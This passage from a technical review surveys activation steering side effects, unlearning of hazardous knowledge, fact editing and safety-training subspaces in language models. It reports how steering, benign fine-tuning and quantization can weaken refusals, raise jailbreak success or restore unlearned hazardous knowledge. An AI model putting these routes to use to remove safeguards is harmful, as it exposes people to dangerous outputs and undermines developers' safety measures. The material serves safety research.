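The direction has length one, so α gives the size of the push relative to the model's ordinary activations. Steering reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of the 67 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The researchers steered only along these directions, but measured side effects on all 67 behaviors.

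They steered at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from coding problems and angry complaints to borderline-harmful requests, and sampled four answers at each strength. A larger model scored every answer on every behavior, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each behavior:

slope = sum of [(α − average α) × score] / sum of (α − average α)²

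Each row of the cross-effect matrix is a steered behavior, each column is a measured one, and each cell holds the average slope over all the prompts. Suppose steering towards thoroughness at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 gives scores for uncertainty disclosure of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 10, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a side effect of 0.4 points. The researchers chose the widest range for each behavior that kept the text coherent.

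Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. Steering the smaller Gemma model to explain its refusals more clearly raised its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions that nobody asked for) by 1.09 points, and steering it to write more secure code raised that score by 0.92.

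Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, while the smallest effect the experiment could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. This control was small, but it suggests that the side effects depend on the direction and don't come from disturbing the model in general.

The scores are less certain. A second judge model agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the most prominent behaviors, their ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

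In all three models, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix of side effects. It runs from terse answers to elaborate ones, which have more initiative, examples and background explanation. With the behaviors on a common scale, the matrix has the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions, so the hundreds of side effects come from a few kinds of change.

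### Opposite effects in opposite directions

The linear example in an earlier section used the same direction to steer and to read each task, so side effects had to be symmetric. If steering task A raised task B, steering B had to raise A by the same amount.

Real side effects often break this rule. Of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. A plausible reason is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model pushed to admit what it doesn't know may do so without answering further.

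Invented numbers show how this can happen when steering and reading use different directions. Let the first number in each pair stand for detail and the second for hedging:

| Behavior | Steering direction | Direction that its score reads |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Steering towards thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.6, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.6, while raising uncertainty disclosure itself by 0.28. The cosine similarity of the two steering directions is −0.6, which wrongly suggests that steering towards thoroughness would suppress uncertainty disclosure. No symmetric measure, including the Jaccard index, can predict both side effects, because it has the same value in either order and the effects have opposite signs.

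Cosine similarity predicted the measured side effects poorly even apart from these pairs. On behaviors that Ong and colleagues had left out of the fit, it explained 6% of the variance in side effects in the smaller Gemma model, 1% in the larger one and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions explained at most 23%, and the best version differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

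### Forecasting side effects

The example suggests comparing the steering direction for one behavior with a probe for the other, since the probe learns what the behavior looks like in ordinary activations. But steering happens several layers before the probe reads the activations, and the layers in between may change the push. Ong and colleagues therefore fitted a matrix, W, that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. Their forecast is:

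predicted side effect = (W × steering direction) · probe direction

They fitted both W and the probes on one or two thousand unsteered answers. Measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model. The table shows the average rank correlation between the side effects each method predicted for a newly steered behavior and the measured effects. It includes only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably.

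| Method | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar measured behavior | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

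Following the direction through the later layers improves the forecast, but a large gap remains. Most of that gap seems to come from the probes, because replacing W's predicted change in activations with the real change improves the forecast little or not at all.

The forecast is more useful for predicting a side effect's sign, meaning whether the behavior will become stronger or weaker. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity can be poor at ranking side effects, but it predicted the sign about as well. It was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was within the margin of error in every model.

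The top tenth of side effects in the forecast also included only about a fifth of the actual largest ones, although the forecast got the sign right for at least 90% of those. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is affected, since some behaviors change no matter what the researchers steer. A developer who had already measured a few dozen steering directions could find the largest effects more reliably by checking the behaviors that usually change most.

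### Damage to refusal

The most worrying side effect is that steering unrelated to safety can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Steering toward harmless concepts, such as the Portuguese language, had a similar effect.

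Two differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the tiny effect of random directions in the cross-effect matrix. Korznikov and colleagues steered several times harder, relative to activation size, than Ong and colleagues did in the Gemma models. They also counted individual failures. If steering makes a model comply with one harmful request in 50, an average score over many kinds of prompt will barely change.

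Steering for a practical purpose can do the same damage. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used harmless examples to steer models towards compliance or answering in JSON, a common data format. Both kinds of steering weakened refusal and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. Steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones.

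Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction helps predict its effect on jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vectors, for traits such as sycophancy and openness, in each of six models. Steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Jailbreaks succeeded less often when the vector pointed along the refusal direction and more often when it pointed against it. The correlation between cosine similarity and jailbreak success had a magnitude of at least 0.78 in 17 of 18 tests.

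Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. Across 46 to 51 directions per model, the correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was between −0.22 and −0.11. Similarity would be a useful check only if the correlation were clearly positive.

The different tests probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues measured compliance with clearly harmful requests, often combined with a jailbreak. Only one of the six prompt sets behind the cross-effect matrix contained borderline-harmful requests, so any effect on real refusals was diluted. The judge's refusal score also counted heavy caveats, which can change with an answer's style.

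Cosine similarity captured only part of the cause, even in the study where it predicted the damage well. Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. In the linear example, this would have eliminated the effect on refusal, but here it reduced the average effect by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Refusal may depend on other directions too, or later layers may convert the rest of the vector into a change in refusal. The harmful concept directions that Korznikov and colleagues examined also had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. A similarity near zero therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe, although a strongly negative one is still a warning sign.

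### Benchmarks of side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at a wider range of damage. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias, then tested the models on 18 datasets. They summarized the side effects as:

overall side effect = √[average of (score with steering − score without steering)²]

Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling out. If two scores change by +10 and −10 points and two others don't change, the average change is zero, but the overall side effect is about 7 points.

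Reasoning changed by less than two points on this measure. The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviors such as sycophancy, at more than ten points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about five in the other models. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would miss most of the damage.

The damage also varied between models. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25 points to the right in one model and 28 to the left in another. Steering Llama to stick to the information in its prompt also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments. Korznikov and colleagues show that strong steering in almost any direction can weaken refusal. These results suggest that the wider pattern of damage depends on the model, the method and the goal, so a vector found safe in one model may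 not be safe in another.

Prompting is an alternative to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models express a chosen concept, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method without also causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

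They also tested steering in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as well as English. For most methods the intended effect transferred well, but the side effects grew. Steering the smaller model with a simple difference-of-means direction raised its score for expressing the concept by 0.31 points out of 2, both in English and in the other languages. But it lowered the score for how well the answers addressed the question by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.11 and 0.20 for prompting. So even when an intervention's intended effect transfers to new cases, its side effects may be larger there than in the original tests.

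### Shared circuitry or a change of style

In these experiments, steering one behavior can change another even if the two share no components. Longer answers have more room for examples and caveats, so steering that lengthens answers may raise both scores even if the model uses a separate circuit for each behavior. Ong and colleagues didn't trace the side effects to neurons or attention heads, so we can't infer from the cross-effect matrix how much circuitry the behaviors share.

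A general shift in style is the simplest explanation for the pattern that accounts for 64% of the variance. The directions that contributed most to the pattern also changed the length of answers most (a correlation of 0.93 or more), but length alone doesn't explain it, since a simple model based on length explained 11% to 19% of the variance in side effects. The judge may also give similar scores to similar-sounding behaviors, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in its scores for unsteered answers accounted for only about a tenth of the variance.

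Style explains less about individual side effects. For 43% to 50% of the significant ones, most of the effect lay outside the main pattern, and at least 80% kept the same sign when the researchers removed that pattern. Measured by squared effects, the pattern accounted for about 70% of significant side effects overall. For those on four core safety behaviors, it accounted for 60% in Qwen but only 41% to 43% in the Gemma models, so much of the effect on safety needs another explanation, at least in Gemma.

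In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, the model answers the tests of bias, morality and political opinion by choosing between fixed answers. This leaves little room for elaboration, so something other than response length must have changed, although the change could be as trivial as a greater tendency to agree with statements in the prompt. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause but stress that this is only a hypothesis.

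Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that side effects are specific to the steering direction. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. A general disturbance should do similar damage either way. But an overlap between two directions could produce this result as easily as a shared computation could. Copying activations from one behavior's runs into the other's could help distinguish these explanations.

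### Steering only when necessary

A developer can limit side effects, even without knowing their cause, by steering only on the prompts that need it. In conditional steering, the developer computes a second direction that identifies those prompts, and steers only when the cosine similarity between the model's activations and that direction exceeds a threshold.

Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two kinds of unconditional steering. The standard version rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. The other version, which lacked this filter, had a stronger effect on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the side effects. Conditional steering, also without the filter, suppressed refusal about as well as the unfiltered version, with side effects close to those of the standard version. It was usually the most effective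 of the three against hallucination and added only minor side effects.

Conditional steering worked poorly for bias because the prompts that needed steering looked too much like ordinary ones, so it often switched on when it shouldn't have. It also can't prevent side effects on the prompts where it switches on. For example, the Llama model steered against hallucination still refused less often.

Another method adjusts the strength of steering for each token. Yang and colleagues found that one version, A-PSR, increased the smaller Gemma model's expression of the chosen concept by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also reduced how well the answers addressed the question by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting, so varying the strength didn't remove the trade-off.

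Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, change the path of the push instead. They fix how closely the new activation must align with the target direction, then choose the activation that minimizes:

expected damage = (new activation − old activation)ᵀ Σ (new activation − old activation)

Σ measures how far the model's activations typically are from zero along each direction, and which directions tend to be active together. If the average squared activation is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a shift of the same size counts as 100 times as much damage along the first. The method therefore steers along little-used directions where it can. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Compared with simply adding a vector, the method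 improved accuracy by up to 20% at the same level of steering success.

Those tests measured success by how often steering made models comply with harmful requests, so they are evidence about whether the method preserves general abilities, not whether it preserves safety. The method could even reduce safety if Σ comes from ordinary text, where the directions that matter for refusal may rarely be active, because it would then treat changes to those directions as minor. Nguyen and colleagues' framework lets developers give chosen features more weight, but they would first have to know which features to protect.

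## Unlearning and editing knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more transmissible may still know how. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that neither a jailbreak nor further training can recover it. Hazardous knowledge is especially hard to remove because much of it also has good uses. Designing a vaccine requires much of the same biology as making a virus more transmissible, and fixing a security flaw requires understanding how an attacker would exploit it. Even ordinary facts are hard to remove without side effects, as Orgad and colleagues found when they pruned the weights behind trivia answers.

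Developers could instead keep hazardous text out of the training data, but they would have to find it first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text. More than half of what it flags is harmless, so using it means discarding over 8% of the training data.

### Training a model to forget

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse instead of better. On its own this would soon wreck the model, so researchers usually train on the retain set at the same time:

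loss = prediction loss on the retain set − λ × prediction loss on the forget set

Training minimizes the total by lowering the first term and raising the second, with λ setting how much forgetting counts. The second term has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model after the knowledge is gone. Weighted gradient ascent reduces this damage by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, raised to a small power. With a power of 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 99% of its loss, while one with a probability of 0.001 keeps 50%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model still predicts with high probability.

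Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles activations instead. On forget text, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction. On retain text, it holds them close to their original values:

loss = |activation on forget text − c × random direction|² + α × |activation on retain text − original activation|²

Here c sets the size of the push, and α sets how strongly the method protects the retain set. Later layers then receive noise instead of the information they normally use.

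With both methods, a change that makes a model worse on the forget set tends to make it worse on the retain set too. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the amount of forgetting fixed and measure how much other knowledge each model loses. Interpretability researchers have long suspected that this loss is greater when the two kinds of knowledge are more entangled, meaning they share more structure inside the model. Testing this required building models that differed in entanglement.

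### Giving knowledge its own components

Shilov and colleagues had developed a suitable tool, selective gradient masking, for a different purpose. They wanted to confine a subject to chosen components during training so that they could delete it afterwards. In a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology, then trained the model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text.

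When the model trains on a biology article, the whole network makes the prediction but only the reserved components change. For a random 10% of the other articles, the researchers switch off the reserved components so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method works well even when some biology text is unlabeled, because once the reserved components specialize in a subject, they also do most of the learning from unlabeled text about it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from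 one million tokens of Spanish text. Less knowledge leaked into the other components in larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiments, the method removed more biology than filtering did when the models kept the same amount of other knowledge. It did so even against a strict filter that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Its main drawback is that developers have to choose what to isolate before they train the model. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the evidence comes from how well the models predict text.

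### A controlled test of entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used selective gradient masking to vary entanglement. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They left the reserved components in place afterwards to test how well standard unlearning methods would work on each model.

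To check that entanglement had changed, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over each test article and measured how far the biology articles lay from the rest. By three measures, more masking moved the biology articles further away. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell roughly into an entangled group and a less entangled group.

Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model with weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularization. The last method trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, and it never uses the forget set. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

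| Unlearning method | Loss of retained knowledge in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled | Loss in subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large | About 4 times as large |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear pattern |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as large, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |

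Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the hardest subjects to protect. They have the most in common with biology, and none of the methods included them in the data used to preserve other knowledge. Masking had also separated biology from these subjects, about two thirds as much as from the others, and that seems to have been enough to protect them under gradient ascent. RMU did so little damage outside biology that differences between the models were hard to detect. Its fourfold difference in the middle column is therefore a ratio between two very small losses, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled ones.

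Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes more than entanglement. It also concentrates biology knowledge in a few components, which might make that knowledge easier to remove even if it shared just as much with other subjects. The models also began with different prediction losses, so the researchers measured each model against its own starting point. Even so, a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgotten knowledge in every model. Finally, they trained only one model at each level of masking.

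Even so, this is the most direct evidence that sharing causes side effects, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It doesn't validate the Jaccard index as a predictor, though, since the researchers measured the distance between activations rather than counting shared components.

### Why forgotten knowledge returns

Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly models relearn biology. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a normally trained model. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps. The model with deleted components took 350, and models trained on filtered data took 325 or 350. The RMU model relearned about seven times as fast as models that had seen little or no biology, so it must have kept much of the biology knowledge it seemed to have lost.

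Deeb and Roger introduced a stricter test in 2024. They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. Since the retraining data don't contain the tested facts, any real recovery must come from knowledge the model kept.

This recovery resembles the linear example, where training on an ordinary task partly undid an intervention that had changed something the task used. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a similar pattern in 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived retraining on other facts, while most later forgetting was reversible. They argue that unlearning usually breaks general representations, which retraining can repair because the retraining data also use them.

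One study compared the weight changes for different sentences in a small Llama model to see how much unlearning one fact affects others. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" would also unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. For facts about unrelated subjects, such as salt containing sodium, the figure was about 10%. These percentages measure how similar the weight changes are, not how often the model then gives a wrong answer.

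For each token, the update to an MLP weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation entering the matrix and the gradient at its output. Both contain a lot that has nothing to do with France, such as the fact that a place name should come next. Sondej and Yang remove the average activation and the 24 directions along which activations vary most:

cleaned activation = activation − its parts along the average and the 24 main directions

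The method does the same for the gradient with 36 directions, then computes the update from the two cleaned vectors. This is like removing the general-purpose direction s from the steering vector in the linear example, except that the method uses frequency instead of knowledge of what the tasks share. It assumes that a direction prominent in many texts isn't specific to the fact.

Sondej and Yang tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After they retrained the model on other facts, the method had still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best existing method on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The ratios are large because the existing methods barely reduced accuracy. None lowered it by more than one percentage point when limited to a 0.1% rise in general prediction loss, so Sondej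 and Yang allowed those methods a 3% rise.

Some of the apparent recovery in tests like these may come from better guessing rather than hazardous knowledge. Among the cybersecurity questions that the model got right more often after retraining, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions.

The method may not extend to safety interventions that target tendencies rather than facts. A hazardous fact is rare, so common directions are unlikely to be essential to it. But a tendency such as deceptiveness may well depend on directions that appear in many texts, and removing those from the update could leave the tendency intact. Sondej and Yang say that unlearning tendencies would need a more elaborate way of choosing what to remove.

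### Dual-use concepts

Most unlearning benchmarks test models on hazardous questions and general ability separately, so a model could do well on both and still lose, say, all of its knowledge of defensive cybersecurity. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) paired 2,583 harmful uses of 68 concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis, with benign uses of the same concepts. They fine-tuned models on both halves of each pair, then applied four methods to unlearn the harmful half.

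A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and helpfulness. Separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SimNPO penalizes the probability of harmful answers, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of itself that gives less weight to harmful tokens.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
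|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half plus examples of refusal | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent stopped the model's harmful behavior mostly by making the model useless. RMU had the best separation of the four unlearning methods, but half that of a model never trained on the harmful examples. Training on refusals also beat all four, but a model can refuse a request without forgetting anything, and the test questions closely resembled the training data.

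RMU did better in larger Qwen models, where separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Some of this increase may not come from unlearning, because separation also rose in the original models, from 0.22 to 0.38. The model affected which concepts were easy to separate more than the method did. Automation was among the three easiest concepts to separate for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three hardest for all four in Llama. Developers therefore can't assume that a concept that is easy to separate in one model will be easy to separate in another.

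Kale and Harris left out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism. Their models had also learned much of the harmful material in a short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from the original training data might be more deeply entangled, in which case these results would be too optimistic.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the benign halves of these pairs to protect useful knowledge directly. He finds the directions that account for 95% of the activations' squared size on benign questions, then restricts the weight change so that it has no effect along them. If the columns of V are those directions, the rule is:

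restricted change = original change × (I − VVᵀ)

An activation made up entirely of protected directions becomes zero when multiplied by the term in brackets, so the change can't affect it. In the last quarter of the layers, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

The method reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every benign question. But its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, where guessing would give 25%. In a Granite model, accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 38% to 28%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52% to 32%. The method barely changed compliance in a third model, which had almost never refused anything.

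Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal without erasing the facts, and his results support this. He also found that hazardous knowledge didn't return during 100 steps of fine-tuning, but the model had lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, so there was very little to recover.

### Rounding the weights

Before releasing a model, developers often compress it by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 at 4 bits per weight). In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that quantization could restore up to 83% of unlearned knowledge.

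*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation. Existing unlearning methods spread a small change over billions of weights, and the average change is 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between allowed values. Most weights therefore round to the value they would have had without unlearning. A few lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change pushes them across it, which moves them by a whole gap. Across billions of weights, such jumps could preserve part of the effect of unlearning.

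That may be why quantization can undo unlearning but doesn't do so reliably. The researchers tested six existing methods on two models with 8 billion parameters and three subjects: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After quantization, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose in 21 of the 36 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in nine. It rose by five percentage points or more in only four cases, and by 13 at most.

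Sadhu and colleagues propose restricting unlearning to the MLPs that matter most for the hazardous answers, then enlarging every change until it is at least as big as the gap between quantized values. Accuracy on hazardous questions then fell slightly further after quantization in all six combinations of model and subject, but the forgetting was incomplete. In Llama, biology accuracy fell from 76% to 43% before quantization and 39% after it. Accuracy on questions the model was supposed to keep answering correctly also fell, from 76% to 52%. An existing method did almost as well on the same test, with 44% before quantization, 42% after it and almost the same score for general knowledge.

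### Editing a single fact

Editing a fact is a narrower task than unlearning a topic, so its transfer and side effects are easier to study. The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the fact's subject (e.g. "Eiffel Tower").

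To move the tower to Rome, ROME first searches for a value that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix, W, so that the tower's key produces the new value. In its simplest form, the change is:

change in W = (new value − old value) × keyᵀ / (key · key)

Multiplying this by the tower's key gives exactly the difference between the two values. For any other subject, the edit adds the same difference multiplied by (key · other key) / (key · key). If another landmark's key has a component along the tower's key that is half as long as the tower's key, its output shifts by half the difference. The full method reduces this spillover by giving less weight to directions that many keys share, much as Sondej and Yang do. The method doesn't depend on attention, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a language model that isn't a transformer.

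The change ROME makes is the product of one column and one row, an unusually simple structure. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer, so ROME is a poor way to hide a change.

In its original tests, ROME did well on paraphrases and on neighboring facts, which are facts about similar subjects that an edit should leave unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, changed every target fact but also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of neighboring prompts. However, the paraphrases were fairly easy because they kept the subject's exact name. The key comes from that name, so an edit should carry over to other sentences that contain it.

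The same reasoning suggests that edits will transfer poorly when the subject has a different name. Sondej and Yang mention an earlier finding that a ROME edit about "cheese" didn't carry over to "fromage". Their own comparison of weight changes suggests that unlearning has the same problem. Unlearning the capital of France in English would affect the same sentence 54% as strongly in German and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The side effect on the English sentence about Madrid would thus be far larger than the intended effect on the Portuguese sentence about Paris.

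An edit should also change whatever follows from it, so a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to make these further changes, which they call ripple effects. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could usually recall the new fact but did badly on questions that combined it with another fact. ROME's design makes such failures likely. A question about famous landmarks in Rome doesn't mention the tower, so it never produces the tower's key, which the edit depends on.

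### Where to make an edit

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They add noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer recognizes it, restore the original activations at a few layers, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = P(correct answer) with noise and restored activations − P(correct answer) with noise alone

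On average, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and edits to those layers also worked best. This suggested that researchers should edit a fact where tracing locates it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. If the assumption were right, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

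In the main test, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted success poorly when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and neighboring facts or used other editing methods. It did little better when the aim was to erase a fact, which is closer to unlearning than replacing one is.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing would correctly identify where the model carries a fact, but not the best place to change it.

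In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had more success by locating the step where a model looks up a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in some of its layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure a component's effect on the answer tend to pick out the extraction components, which many facts share. Editing those components may keep the model from using a fact to answer one kind of question, while leaving the fact in the residual stream for others.

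To find the lookup step, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the athlete's sport at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They repeated this with components chosen by causal tracing and other methods, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The edits to the lookup step transferred much better to a new format. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, models with these edits gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way. After retraining on the original sports of half the athletes, they recovered about 20% of the forgotten information about the other half, compared with up to 63% for models with tracing-based edits. The tracing-based edits also seemed to leave the original fact in place,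 since probes could still detect almost every athlete's true sport in the early layers.

The advantage was smaller when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once. Lookup edits also did best on a broader set of facts, but none of the edited models relearned those facts, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish the methods.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly tested whether an edit worked in a format close to the original. Edits at many locations pass that test. Location seems to matter more for whether the edit carries over to other formats and survives retraining.

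Sadhu and colleagues found some further evidence for choosing the location carefully. Targeting their chosen MLPs in Llama reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 43% and left general knowledge at 57%, compared with 50% and 47% when they targeted a random selection of the same size. They tried only one random selection, so some of the difference could be chance.

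## Safety training and narrow fine-tuning

Developers choose a model's training examples but not which of its components change. Safety training can therefore alter components that ordinary tasks also use, and later training on an ordinary task can undo its effects. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, which is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

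If safety training changed a distinct part of the weights, developers could preserve its effects by not updating that part in later training. Several proposed defenses assume something like this.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started by comparing each chat model with its base model, the version from before chat and safety training:

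alignment update = weights of the chat model − weights of the base model

They then applied singular value decomposition to the update for each weight matrix. This standard technique ranks directions by how large the update is along each one. The top directions form the candidate safety subspace.

Next, they trained the chat model further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and split the new update into two parts. If the columns of U are the top directions, the parts are:

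parallel part = UUᵀ × new update

orthogonal part = (I − UUᵀ) × new update

Adding only the parallel part to the chat model shows how much of the new learning works through the candidate subspace. If that subspace were specific to safety, the parallel part should contain much of what the model learned from harmful answers and little of what it learned from mathematics.

The table shows Ponkshe and colleagues' results from keeping only the parallel part, using the top quarter of the directions, and from a comparison using a subspace of the same size derived from a random matrix. A language model rated harm from 1 to 5.

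| Model | Math accuracy, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm score, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
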